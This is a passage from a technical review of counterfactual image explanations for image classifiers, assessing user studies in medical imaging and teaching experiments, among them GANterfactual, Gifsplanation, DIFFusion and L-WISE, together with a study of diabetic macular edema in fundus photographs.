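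The exclusions may have slightly favoured counterfactuals. The researchers excluded 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals and 9 of the 80 who saw the plain grid. If counterfactuals confused more people, excluding the most confused would make counterfactuals look more helpful than they were.

The participants also had an easier task than an expert looking for an unknown sign, because they worked from a list that included every relevant property. The study therefore tests whether people recognise a relevant feature when someone suggests it, whereas an ophthalmologist looking at an edited retinal image also has to think of the feature.

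### A background that should not have moved

The written answers show why people made mistakes about the background. Of the participants who saw counterfactuals, 29 wrote that the background did not change and so called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change. Nine of them thought it was too slight to matter, but 12 concluded that the background was relevant. About 13 of the participants who saw counterfactuals got the background wrong, so these 12 account for nearly all the errors.

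The background did change slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure each property and ran it on the edited images. Along a typical row, leg position changed by 0.662, shape by 0.624 and colour by 0.440, while the background changed by 0.045, about 5 per cent of its range. That was enough to mislead people who were looking for any change.

The generator was the exact inverse of the classifier, so there was no separate generator to blame. An exact inverse guarantees that the edited image has the intended score, but it does not guarantee that irrelevant properties stay the same. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that $w = (1, 0)$ and that changing the background moves the features along $(0, 1)$. The background then has no effect on the score. But if moving the legs shifts the features along $(1, 0.2)$, a step along $w$ requires both changes:

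$$(1, 0) = (1, 0.2) - 0.2 \times (0, 1)$$

The legs move by 1 and the background by $-0.2$, although the classifier ignores the background. The group's measurements are consistent with this kind of geometry. On average, changing the legs moved the features at about 80 degrees to $w$, so a step along $w$ was far from a pure change in leg position.

The plain grid had no such problem because its images were unedited and their backgrounds varied at random. This suggests using both displays. A viewer could look for candidate features in the counterfactuals, then check in the sorted grid whether each one varies with the classifier's score. Sixt and colleagues did not test this combination.

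### Satisfaction, trust, prediction and identification

Researchers have also evaluated counterfactual images by asking people whether they like the images, trust the classifier or can predict its answers. None of these measures can replace a test of whether people identify the right features.

| Measure | What the viewer does | What decides whether the viewer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rates the explanation | Nothing, because it is an opinion |
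| Trust | Rates how far to rely on the classifier | How reliable the classifier is |
| Prediction | Says how the classifier will answer | The classifier's actual answer |
| Identification | Says which features the classifier uses | An independent record of those features |

People can feel that they understand a classifier when they don't, and they can identify a feature it uses without changing how much they trust it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. If the researchers had measured only willingness to use the model, they could have wrongly concluded that these participants had missed the bias.

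### Laypeople and a pneumonia classifier

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, measured satisfaction, trust and prediction in a single study. They trained a CycleGAN to turn chest X-rays that a classifier labelled "pneumonia" into ones it labelled "normal", and vice versa. An extra loss penalised edits that the classifier did not assign to the intended class. With this loss, 94.7 per cent of edits changed the classifier's label, compared with 37.8 per cent for an ordinary CycleGAN.

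The study included 118 people, only eight of whom reported any experience in health care. Each saw 12 X-rays, and the classifier was wrong about half of them. Participants could move a slider to blend the X-ray into a counterfactual image or into one of two kinds of heatmap. The LIME heatmap highlights whole patches of the image, while LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) works pixel by pixel. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's answer and then learned what it was.

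People who saw counterfactuals predicted the model's answers better than people who saw LRP or LIME heatmaps. The differences were about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. People in the counterfactual group were also more satisfied with the explanations. They were more confident than the heatmap groups only when their predictions were correct, which suggests that they were not simply overconfident.

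However, the prediction task gave counterfactuals an advantage that has little to do with understanding. A counterfactual image always moves away from the classifier's answer. If the slider makes cloudy lungs clearer, the classifier's answer must have been "pneumonia", and if it makes clear lungs cloudier, the answer must have been "normal". Participants could learn this rule from the feedback and predict nearly every answer correctly without looking closely at the original X-ray. The heatmaps gave no equally direct clue. A better test would have people study some counterfactuals and then predict the classifier's answers to new X-rays shown without explanations.

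Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the classifier relies on, a closer test of whether they could identify the features it uses. Two annotators gave up to two points for mentioning cloudiness as a sign of pneumonia and clearness as a sign of health. The counterfactual group's descriptions scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than those of the LRP heatmap group and 0.66 higher than those of the LIME heatmap group. People who saw heatmaps often named parts of the body instead, such as the abdomen, spine or armpits.

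The dataset defined its disease class by cloudy areas in the lungs, so the researchers scored answers on the assumption that the classifier used cloudiness. That is plausible, but unlike Sixt and colleagues, they did not measure the classifier's features. If the classifier had relied partly on something else, an answer that named it would have received no points. The study also had no group that saw only sorted X-rays, so it shows that counterfactuals worked better than two kinds of heatmap, but not that people need generated images.

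Trust should be measured separately because it may not match how well people can predict a classifier's answers. People trusted the classifier more with counterfactuals than with LRP, but not significantly more than with LIME. The LIME group, however, predicted the classifier's answers much less well than the counterfactual group. Mertes and colleagues conclude that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified.

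The edits were deliberately bold, because training pushed the classifier towards complete certainty in the new class. Mertes and colleagues think this suited laypeople but might seem exaggerated to experts. They expect the advantage to be greatest when the classifier depends on texture, as it probably did here, and advise testing other kinds of images.

### Residents who rated their own understanding

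Singla and colleagues asked 12 radiology residents to evaluate explanations of a classifier for cardiomegaly. The residents had each completed medical school and at least one year of specialist training. For each of six X-rays, they made their own diagnosis and saw the classifier's answer without an explanation. They then saw a saliency map, a CycleGAN video and a progressive exaggeration video in random order.

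The residents rated the statement "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.14 with no explanation, 3.31 with the saliency map, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with progressive exaggeration. Only the difference between progressive exaggeration and no explanation was statistically significant. The analysis treated all 72 ratings of each explanation as independent, although they came from 12 people, so the evidence is weaker than the reported $p = 0.018$ suggests. According to the paper's text, residents chose progressive exaggeration as the most helpful explanation 57 per cent of the time, but one of its tables gives an average of 0.24 for that choice.

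The residents' comments are more informative than their ratings. In 23 responses to the classifier's answer shown without an explanation, residents said they understood the classifier because its answer was correct or because they assumed it reasoned as they did. One supposed it was measuring the width of the heart against the chest, though the residents had seen nothing that could show this. A high rating for understanding can therefore come from a resident's own knowledge of cardiomegaly.

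Some residents said the saliency maps highlighted parts of the heart but left out its border, which they need to judge its size. In 33 responses, residents reported better understanding with progressive exaggeration, including comments that it made sense for the classifier to look at the heart's borders. The residents may have been right, but the generator could also have added the sign they expected even if the classifier didn't use it.

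In 17 responses to the progressive exaggeration videos, residents noticed changes in density, brightness or contrast that they considered irrelevant to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to use such changes as a shortcut. But residents made the same number of these comments about the videos from CycleGAN, which had no access to the classifier. Its changes must have come from the generator or from differences between the normal and abnormal X-rays. The same could be true of progressive exaggeration, so the comments are not enough to tell whether the classifier uses density.

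Residents also rated the CycleGAN images as more realistic (an average of 4.55 compared with 4.24) and more like the same patient (4.51 compared with 4.14). But in 23 responses, residents saw no real change in the CycleGAN videos, which may help explain the high scores.

### Radiologists and false alarms

*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) tested whether counterfactual images help radiologists recognise when a classifier is wrong.

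Their method adds a separately trained autoencoder to an existing classifier. The encoder compresses an X-ray into latent coordinates $z$, and the decoder $D$ turns the coordinates back into an image. The program moves the coordinates along the gradient of the classifier's output:

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

Decoding $z_\lambda$ for a series of $\lambda$ values gives a short looping video in which the finding fades. Unlike an invertible network, an autoencoder loses detail. Encoding and decoding X-rays that had a finding lowered the classifier's probability for that finding by 0.12 on average, so some of what the classifier used was lost before any editing.

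Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 positive predictions, 40 for each of six findings. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each prediction once with three gradient heatmaps and once with the video and a heatmap made from it. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the prediction and whether the model relied on the correct feature.

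A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. With the videos, confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale ($p = 0.01$). Confidence in false positives also rose, by 0.04 points, but this change was not statistically significant. The gap in confidence between correct and false predictions grew by only about 0.11 points. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower scores for false positives and saw a risk of overconfidence, although they note that some labels may have been wrong.

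*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, breaks the results down by finding. For a mass in the lung, confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. In some of the false positives, the classifier had mistaken a port (a small implanted device for giving drugs) for a mass, and the video revealed this by showing the port shrinking. Mass was one of the two findings with the best results out of six, so the changes in confidence may partly reflect chance.

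For pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, one radiologist suspected that the classifier was responding to chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The explanations barely overlapped with the areas that experts had marked as pneumothorax, which is consistent with this suspicion but could have other causes. Cohen and colleagues point out that the 224 by 224 pixel images were probably too coarse to show the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung. The "correct feature" question cannot settle whether the radiologist was right, because it is only about whether the model seems to use what a radiologist would use.

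The other radiologist said that the model often seemed to look at the boundary of an abnormality rather than the abnormality itself. This impression may reflect the display more than the classifier. When an object shrinks in a video, most of the pixels that change are at its edge, so a heatmap of the changes will outline it even if the classifier responds to the object as a whole.

### Known answers beyond the synthetic animals

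Studies outside medical imaging also give mixed results. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used counterfactual images to explain programs that play video games. The images significantly improved people's understanding of the programs' strategies, but people were not satisfied with the explanations and did not get better at judging how much to trust each program. LIME had roughly the opposite result in the pneumonia study, where trust was high and understanding low.

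In *For Better or Worse* (2023), participants played a game that had no images to interpret, then said which plants mattered for success. Those who received no counterfactual explanations identified the plants best, scoring 6.70 out of 10. Those who saw how a choice could have turned out better scored 6.62, and those who saw how it could have turned out worse scored 5.24. The difference between the two highest scores is far too small to show that counterfactuals did harm. But the results do not show that counterfactuals reliably help people identify relevant features, and they suggest that the direction of the comparison matters. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the results of user tests as mixed and sometimes inconclusive, and notes that people's familiarity with the subject may have a larger effect than the explanations.

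Specialists know medical images better than laypeople know synthetic animals, which could help or hinder them. A radiologist will recognise subtle anatomy that a layperson would miss, but may assume that the classifier uses the textbook sign. The studies by Singla et al. and Cohen et al. cannot separate these effects because it was not known which features the classifiers relied on.

*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) plants a known feature in chest X-rays by adding a black dot with a radius of nine pixels to the centre of 90 per cent of the images labelled as sick and a few of the healthy ones. If a classifier relies on the dot, a counterfactual edit should add or remove it, so researchers can check the edit directly.

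The same design could test radiologists if researchers first measured how strongly the classifier relied on the planted feature and added a group that saw only sorted real X-rays. A faint change in lung texture, planted in the same proportions, would be a better test than a black dot, which is too easy to see and name. It would be closer to the kind of sign researchers hope counterfactual images will reveal.

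## Whether studying edited pairs teaches people to classify new images

Learning which features a classifier uses doesn't necessarily teach someone to classify new images. A radiologist might work out from edited X-rays that a classifier relies on a faint lung texture, but still be unable to judge that texture in an ordinary X-ray.

People can learn to predict a classifier's answers without learning to do its task, and the reverse is also true. Someone who discovers that a classifier for low haemoglobin responds to eyeliner can predict some of its answers, but will diagnose badly in a clinic where nobody wears makeup. A student who learns the signs of anaemia from a textbook can diagnose patients while knowing nothing about the classifier. To test whether people can do the task, researchers give them new, unedited images and compare their answers with the true labels.

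### Swapping parts of birds

Early teaching experiments used birds because most people can't tell similar species apart. Goyal and colleagues taught people with their region-swapping method, which works on real photographs. In each session, a participant learned to distinguish two species, called Alpha and Bravo, by classifying nine training photographs with an example of each species on the screen. After a wrong answer, the program showed the photograph next to one of the other species and highlighted the region in each that most affected the classifier's decision. The participant then classified five test photographs from memory.

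Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning took part, each doing about six sessions. They scored 78.8 per cent on the test photographs with region swaps as feedback, 74.3 per cent with saliency maps, and 71.1 per cent when told only that they were wrong. Researchers usually require 95 per cent confidence to call a difference significant, but the advantage of region swaps reached only 87 per cent over no explanation and 51 per cent over saliency maps. In a smaller study, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4 per cent with region swaps and 61.7 per cent without explanations.

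Participants in these studies could see the whole bird, so they may have learned from parts that the program had not highlighted. *SCOUT* (2020) darkened everything outside the highlighted regions to prevent this. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) expanded that experiment from one pair of species to 155 pairs, with 25 paid online workers.

Vandenhende and colleagues also changed how the program chooses regions. The earlier method could match a wing in one photograph with a head in the other, because it considered only the effect on the classifier. Their version looks for the swap with the highest value of

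$$\log g_{c'} + 0.4\,\log L_s$$

where $g_{c'}$ is the classifier's probability for the other species after the swap, and $L_s$ is an estimate from another network of how likely the two regions are to show the same body part.

The workers studied ten pairs of photographs, blurred everywhere except the chosen regions, and then classified ten test examples. The group ran the study once with randomly chosen pairs and once with pairs on which its method was better at matching body parts.

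| Source of the highlighted regions | Test accuracy, random pairs | Test accuracy, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same-part swaps | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Swaps by the method of Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| *SCOUT* | 77.4% | 62.8% |

The results for the selected pairs suggest that people learn little from seeing a wing next to a head. They don't show how much better the new method usually is, because the researchers selected pairs that favoured it. With random pairs, the advantage was only three or four percentage points, and the main text gives no margin of error. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped people learn.

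The workers also saw only the first swap for each pair. In the paper's other tests on these birds, the classifier's answer changed after an average of 6.8 swaps with the same-part rule and 5.5 without it, so most of what the workers studied was only the first step towards a counterfactual image.

### Moving an image by the difference between two classes

In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn from edits to a whole image. Their method, DIFFusion, turns an image of one class into an image of another while keeping as much of the original as possible. It uses an existing diffusion model that generates images from a CLIP vector, which is a numerical summary of an image.

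Each step of a diffusion model's reverse process combines a calculated mean with some random noise. DIFFusion works out which noise would have produced the original photograph. It first adds noise to the photograph at every level, which gives a series of noisy images $x_t$. It then calculates the noise needed to get from each image to the slightly cleaner one before it:

$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c)}{\sigma_t}$$

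Here $c$ is the photograph's CLIP vector, $\mu_\theta$ is the mean the diffusion model calculates, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise at that step. The results are called noise maps. Running the reverse process with these noise maps and the same $c$ recovers the original photograph, while changing only $c$ produces a new image that retains much of the original's layout and detail.

To choose the new vector, the program averages the CLIP vectors of the training images in each class and adds the difference to $c$:

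$$\hat c = c + \omega\,(\bar c_{\text{target}} - \bar c_{\text{source}})$$

The weight $\omega$ was 2 for most datasets. The program can also skip some of the early reverse steps, where the image is noisiest. Skipping more steps keeps the result closer to the original.

For each photograph, the group made ten edits of different strengths. Starting with the weakest, they kept the first edit that changed the prediction of an ensemble of three classifiers. The ensemble determined only the strength of the edit, since the direction came entirely from the class averages.

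DIFFusion needs few images to compute an average. For most of the datasets, its edits stopped getting closer to the originals once each class had about 50 images, whereas StylEx needed more than 100,000 to train its generator. However, DIFFusion's diffusion model may need some further training on unusual images. This training raised its success rate at changing the classifiers' answer from 31 to 100 per cent for butterflies and from 52 to 98 per cent for retinal scans.

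### Three minutes of study

The teaching study used two tasks. One was to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, which look very similar but have a black line across the wings. The other was to tell apart simulated images of gas flowing around a black hole in two regimes, MAD (magnetically arrested) and SANE (standard and normal evolution).

According to Chiquier and colleagues, astronomers have no established description of how MAD and SANE images differ. Editing images towards SANE made the wisps of gas more uniform and the photon ring, a bright ring around the black hole, less prominent. The group says black hole experts had not identified these differences themselves.

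The participants were undergraduate and graduate students with no prior knowledge of either subject, who volunteered in exchange for baked goods. They formed three groups of ten, and each group had three minutes to study:

- The **unpaired group** spent all three minutes on a folder of labelled images from both classes.
- The **rival group** spent one minute on that folder and two minutes on videos that changed original images into another method's edits, one minute for each direction.
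- The **DIFFusion group** did the same with DIFFusion's edits.

The study material included only edits that had changed the classifiers' answer. Participants then each labelled 50 images, 25 from each class. The paper does not state whether any of these images had appeared in the study material, so some correct answers could in principle reflect memory.

| Study material | Black holes: mean score (standard deviation) | Butterflies: mean score (standard deviation) |
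|---|---|---|
| Unpaired images | 78.6% (13.7) | 61.6% (22.8) |
| Rival edits | 77.2% (11.5) | 62.8% (16.8) |
| DIFFusion edits | 90.8% (4.8) | 87.8% (10.4) |

The rival group also watched videos, so the video format alone can't explain why the DIFFusion group did better.

The standard deviations suggest that DIFFusion helped most of the people who would otherwise have missed the difference. If everyone in the DIFFusion group had been equally good at the black hole task, their scores on the 50-image test would still have had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points by chance. The actual figure was only slightly higher, at 4.8. In the unpaired group, chance would account for about 5.8 points, but the actual figure was 13.7. Evidently only some people in that group found a useful difference in the folder of labelled images.

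### What ten people per group can show

The black hole scores are enough to rework the comparison between the DIFFusion and unpaired groups. The two groups are the same size, so their combined standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{13.7^2+4.8^2}{2}} \approx 10.3$$

Dividing the difference between the means by $s$ gives the effect size, and multiplying that by a factor for the group size gives the $t$ statistic:

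$$d = \frac{90.8-78.6}{10.3} \approx 1.2 \qquad\qquad t = d\,\sqrt{\frac{10}{2}} \approx 2.7$$

This corresponds to a $p$-value of 0.016, as the paper reports. The standard deviations differ widely, but a version of the test that allows for this gives a $p$-value of about 0.02, so the conclusion is the same with either test.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 3 to 22 percentage points, so the study is reasonable evidence that DIFFusion's edits helped these students, but the benefit could have been small or very large. For butterflies, the improvement was 26 points, with an interval from about 10 to 43.

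Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With ten people per group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect size is about 1.3 or more. If the true effect is smaller, the study will reach statistical significance mainly when chance makes the effect look larger than it is. A larger repeat of the black hole study could easily find an improvement of less than 12 points.

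The paper does not report random assignment to the groups, so the groups could have differed from the start, for example if students joined with friends from the same course. The students took no pretest that would have revealed such a difference.

The test also doesn't show what the students learned to look for, because nobody asked them. They could have sorted the butterflies by the black line alone, so a sentence telling them to look for it might have taught them as much as the videos, and in a few seconds. Nobody had such a sentence for the black holes before the edits existed, but the researchers could then have described the wisps and the ring to a fourth set of students. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether seeing the edits helps more than being told what changes in them.

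Chiquier and colleagues also edited retinal OCT scans, turning normal retinas into ones with drusen and vice versa, but did not use these scans in the teaching study. They tested no specialists. They also did not retest the students, so it is unknown whether the skill lasted beyond the session.

### Why the rival edits did not help

The rival method inverts the photograph in much the same way but describes each class with a made-up word learned from example images. It computes the noise maps using the word for the original class and redraws the image using the word for the target class. Such words were designed to put a familiar object into new scenes, and Chiquier and colleagues argue that they do not preserve an image's structure well.

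On butterflies, the rival edits always changed the classifiers' prediction, but they altered the image more than DIFFusion's edits did (average LPIPS distance of 0.289 versus 0.218). They also failed to add the line across the wings, so people who studied these videos saw many changes but not the one that would have helped them most.

On black holes, the rival edits probably changed the images too little. They changed the classifiers' prediction only half the time, and their average LPIPS distance was 0.045, compared with 0.076 for DIFFusion. The students saw only the successful edits, but a classifier's prediction can change without any visible sign of the target class appearing in the image, as with adversarial examples. Chiquier and colleagues similarly note that DIFFusion's edits took on visible features of SANE images even when other methods also changed the classifiers' prediction.

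These explanations fit the results, but the study did not test them. The group chose this rival method because its images stayed closest to the originals. For black holes, that criterion favoured a method that changed the images very little. A version that used ordinary class names as text changed the classifiers' output for 73 per cent of the black holes, and people might have learned more from it.

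The results do not rule out a modest benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the rival and unpaired groups runs from about −13 to 10 points for black holes and from −18 to 20 for butterflies. The rival group also did about as well as people who had three minutes with the labelled folder, despite having only one minute with it, perhaps because the videos included real images too.

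### Differences between classes and explanations of a classifier

DIFFusion's edits do not show what the three classifiers learned, although they count as counterfactual images because they are realistic and change the classifiers' predictions. In classifier-guided diffusion, the gradient of the classifier under study helps determine what changes, whereas DIFFusion would make the same changes with three other classifiers, and only the strength of the edit might differ.

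A simplified, invented example shows the problem. Suppose an image of a grass has just two coordinates, one for the shape of the plant and one for how green the background is. One species averages $(0.3, 0.2)$ and the other $(0.4, 0.6)$, so with $\omega = 2$ the edit adds

$$2 \times (0.1,\ 0.4) = (0.2,\ 0.8)$$

In an average image of the first species, the edit moves the plant value from 0.3 to 0.5 and the background value from 0.2 to 1.0, so the background changes four times as much as the plant. Suppose one classifier uses only the plant and switches its answer at 0.35, while another uses only the background and switches at 0.4. The edit changes both classifiers' answers. Anyone who saw it would probably say that the background mattered, and would be wrong about the classifier that uses the plant.

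Chiquier and colleagues edited photographs of squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, to look more like Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones, and the background changed more than the plant. In another dataset, where dachshunds appeared in jungles and corgis in deserts, the edits changed the dogs more than the scenery. They suggest this is because dogs stand out more clearly from their surroundings than grasses do. A researcher who could not already tell the two grasses apart would have had no obvious warning that the edits were misleading.

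A test on new photographs from the same dataset might not reveal that someone had mistakenly learned to sort the grasses by background, because the new photographs would have the same bias. The person would fail only with plants photographed somewhere else, such as in a botanical garden. In medicine, people could similarly learn to recognize the camera or the hospital, so a high score on new images from the same hospital would not prove that they had learned a sign of disease.

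An edit based on averages can also omit a feature that a classifier uses. Suppose veins are always medium width in healthy eyes, but in diseased eyes half are narrow and half are wide, so the average width is the same in both classes. If the CLIP vector represents width as a single number, the edit does not change the width, although a classifier could use it to detect disease.

The edits do not depend on a classifier, which can be an advantage for teaching a task because they do not inherit a classifier's blind spots. But the study's success is not evidence that edited images can teach people what a particular classifier has learned. Testing this would require showing people edits guided by that classifier and then testing them on new images.

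### Easier photographs instead of edited ones

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, did use a classifier's gradients to teach people, but their images were not counterfactual. They changed each image to look more like its own class, for example by enlarging the distinctive wing spots of a moth. The program looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$, that gives the highest value of

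$$L_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c \neq \text{true}} L_c(x+\delta)$$

where $L_{\text{true}}$ is a robust classifier's logit for the correct class, and the rest is its average logit for the other classes in the set $C$.

Talbot and colleagues also used the classifier to find easy images. In an earlier task with common animals, people had made fewer mistakes on images with a higher logit for the correct class. They could therefore start a lesson with easy, strongly enhanced images and move towards ordinary ones.

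Participants recruited online were randomly assigned to different lessons, with about 30 people in most conditions and about 60 in some control groups. Each lesson had 128 training images with feedback, followed by 40 new, unedited test images without feedback. One task was to identify four species of moth and another was to distinguish four kinds of skin lesion, so guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

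| Training images | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images in random order | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced images, with the enhancement fading out | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced images in mixed order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier real images, becoming harder | 49% | 44% |
| Easier real images in mixed order | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and easier images, becoming ordinary | 60% | 47% |

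The complete method also helped in a third task, identifying precancerous tissue in microscope images of the colon. In all three tasks, people finished training at least 20 per cent faster than the control group.

Training with enhanced images helped people classify unedited ones. This evidence is stronger than the DIFFusion study's because the groups were larger and randomly assigned. But training with easier real images in mixed order worked just as well as training with enhancement that gradually faded. Combining enhancement with easier images gave slightly higher scores than either method, but the differences were not significant.

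The DIFFusion study compared edited images with a folder of real ones that nobody had chosen for clarity. A folder of especially clear images of monarchs and viceroys might have reduced DIFFusion's advantage, and it would have contained no artifacts from a generator.

Enhancing images and choosing easy ones can both give learners too narrow an idea of a class. Talbot and colleagues found that strong enhancement made harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs. This sharpens the contrast with melanomas, which often have irregular borders, but hides how much real moles vary. Choosing only easy images could leave out unusual cases. The skin images came mostly from people with pale skin, so enhancement might teach people to recognise melanoma only as it typically looks on pale skin.

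### Doctors and medical students

None of the participants in these studies were specialists, and no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether edited pairs make clinicians or trainees more accurate on new, real images. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, for which they recruited 26 medical students and 16 doctors online.

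In the study's counterfactual task, participants saw a real chest X-ray of a patient who was healthy or had pneumonia or pleural effusion. They then saw two generated images of the same patient with the other two conditions, and indicated on a slider which one showed a named condition. The score measures how close the slider was to the correct end, not the percentage of correct answers. The average score was 67.0 per cent, and rose by 6.8 per cent from the first half of the 18 trials to the second.

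This increase is weak evidence of learning. Participants received no feedback, and there was no control group, so they may simply have become used to the slider or the look of the generated images. The result was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), and the analysis is unclear because the methods section describes paired tests, which compare each person's two scores, but the reported degrees of freedom are too high for a paired test with 42 people.

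The participants had diagnosed ordinary and generated X-rays earlier in the session, but they did not repeat that task after the counterfactual task, so the study can't show whether any improvement carried over to real patients. Mohr and colleagues propose adding feedback that tells participants which signs to look for. This might help them learn, but a study would need a group that received the same feedback with real X-rays to separate the benefit of the feedback from that of the edited images.

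The edits came from a generator built on assumed causes and effects and were not made to explain a classifier. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that the images teach known diseases, which doesn't establish that doctors can learn a new sign from a classifier.

Practising on generated images may also prepare people poorly for real ones. In the earlier diagnostic task, participants were less accurate on generated X-rays than on real ones. Mohr and colleagues suggest that the generated images may contain slight artifacts or lack subtle features of real X-rays. Ilanchezian and colleagues propose using their retinal edits in medical training and to show patients with diabetes how good or poor control of blood sugar could affect their eyes. They did not test whether anyone learned from the edits.

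## Testing a named feature on real images

When an ophthalmologist reports wider veins in a generated image of an eye, that feature is a hypothesis until someone tests it on real photographs. The finding applies to patients only if vein width also differs between the classes in real photographs, and to the classifier only if the classifier responds to vein width in them.

Researchers can test the hypothesis on real images in five ways:

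1. Measure the feature in photographs that nobody used to train the models or form the hypothesis, and compare the classes.
2. Check whether the measurement predicts the classifier's output as well as the true label.
3. Cover the feature or change it by hand, and run the classifier again.
4. Compare patients who are alike in other respects, such as age and ethnicity.
5. Repeat the measurements with another camera, hospital or country.

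The second test needs care because a good classifier's output follows the label. Any feature that differs between men and women will be correlated with the output of a classifier for sex, even if the classifier ignores it. One remedy is to fit

$$z_i = a + b\,m_i + c\,y_i + e_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for photograph $i$, $m_i$ is the measured feature, $y_i$ is the label (1 for a man, 0 for a woman) and $e_i$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $b$ shows whether, among people of the same sex, those with more of the feature get higher scores. If they do, the classifier may still be using something else that accompanies the feature, which is why the third test is also necessary.

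Software can make the measurements more consistent. *Retinalysis-Vascx* (Vargas Quiros, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolbox that measures blood vessels in fundus photographs.

### Swelling in a flat photograph

In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) formed a hypothesis from edited images and tested it with measurements on real ones. They studied diabetic macular edema, which thickens the centre of the retina. An OCT scan shows the thickness directly, but a fundus photograph doesn't record depth. Doctors who screen with photographs therefore look for hard exudates, yellow fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling. This method misses many cases and raises many false alarms.

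In earlier work, some of the same researchers trained one type of network on the same photographs with two sets of labels. The AUC was 0.74 when the labels came from doctors' readings of the photographs and 0.85 when they came from doctors' readings of OCT scans, so the second network must have found something in the photographs that the doctors had not used.

To find out what the network was using, the group took 7,072 photographs, each with an OCT scan taken at the same time. They first rebuilt the better network, which scored 0.847. They then cut circles of different sizes out of the photographs, centred on either the optic disc or the fovea (the central point of the macula), and trained a new network on each of the 16 cropped versions. Most of the useful information lay around the fovea. Because each cropped version had its own network, this test shows where the information is, but not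 strictly what the original network uses. Saliency maps of the two original networks were consistent with this result, with the OCT-trained network's map centred on the macula and the other network's map on the exudates.

The group next trained a CycleGAN to turn photographs with edema into photographs without it, and vice versa. They kept it separate from the network they wanted to explain, so that it could not learn to add hidden signals aimed at that network. They then used the network as an independent check of the edits on 200 photographs. If the edits had swapped the two classes perfectly, the network's AUC would have dropped from 0.85 to 0.15. The AUC fell, and fell further when the researchers passed the edited images through the CycleGAN again.

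Repeated passes also made the changes large enough for people to see. Exudates appeared in edits towards edema and faded in edits towards health, as the researchers expected. The area around the fovea also became lighter in edits towards edema and darker in edits towards health. This change in brightness was so slight that it was visible only after several passes, and it was easiest to see in an animation.

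Like DIFFusion's edits, these images show how two classes differ. They are evidence about the network only because they changed its scores, and the exudates alone could have caused that change.

### Thirty colour averages

To test what they had seen, Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured colour in the original photographs. They drew ten concentric circles around the fovea and averaged the red, green and blue inside each one, which gives thirty numbers per photograph. They report that the circles were 5 mm apart, but this can't be a distance on the retina, because the largest circle would be wider than the eye.

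The circles overlap, so a simple formula can compare the centre with its surroundings by giving a small circle a positive weight and a larger one a negative weight. The group trained two simple classifiers on these numbers, a linear one and a neural network with a single hidden layer:

| Input | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour averages | 0.724 | 0.763 |
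| Whether exudates are present | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Both | 0.814 | 0.822 |

The presence of exudates alone does as well as the network that learned from doctors' readings of the photographs, which suggests that this network had learned little else. Adding the colours closes about three quarters of the gap to the better network:

$$\frac{0.822-0.741}{0.847-0.741} \approx 0.76$$

A version of the better network that also learned to predict other patient information had reached 0.89. The colours close just over half the gap to that version.

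The colours around the fovea therefore contain information about edema that the presence of exudates alone does not. This information may not be the brightening seen in the edits, because the thirty averages capture any colour difference that varies with distance from the fovea. For example, they could reflect the number of exudates, since the other input records only whether any are present. A stricter test would use a single number, the brightness of the fovea relative to a ring around it. The scores may also be slightly too high because they come from the group's tuning set, which researchers normally use to adjust their models.

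A similar AUC does not show that the simple classifiers and the network respond to the same thing, because they could be wrong about different patients. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested whether the colours predict the label, but not whether they predict the network's score for each photograph, or whether brightening the fovea of a real photograph by hand changes that score, though both tests would be fairly easy.

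They offer a physical explanation for the brightening. A healthy fovea is a small pit, and swelling may change its shape, which would change how the retina reflects light. In the abstract, they describe the study as explaining the underlying mechanism, but in the supplement they acknowledge that this interpretation needs more validation with paired OCT scans and photographs. A study of such pairs could check whether eyes with a shallower pit on the scan have a brighter fovea in the photograph.

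### More visible choroidal vessels in men

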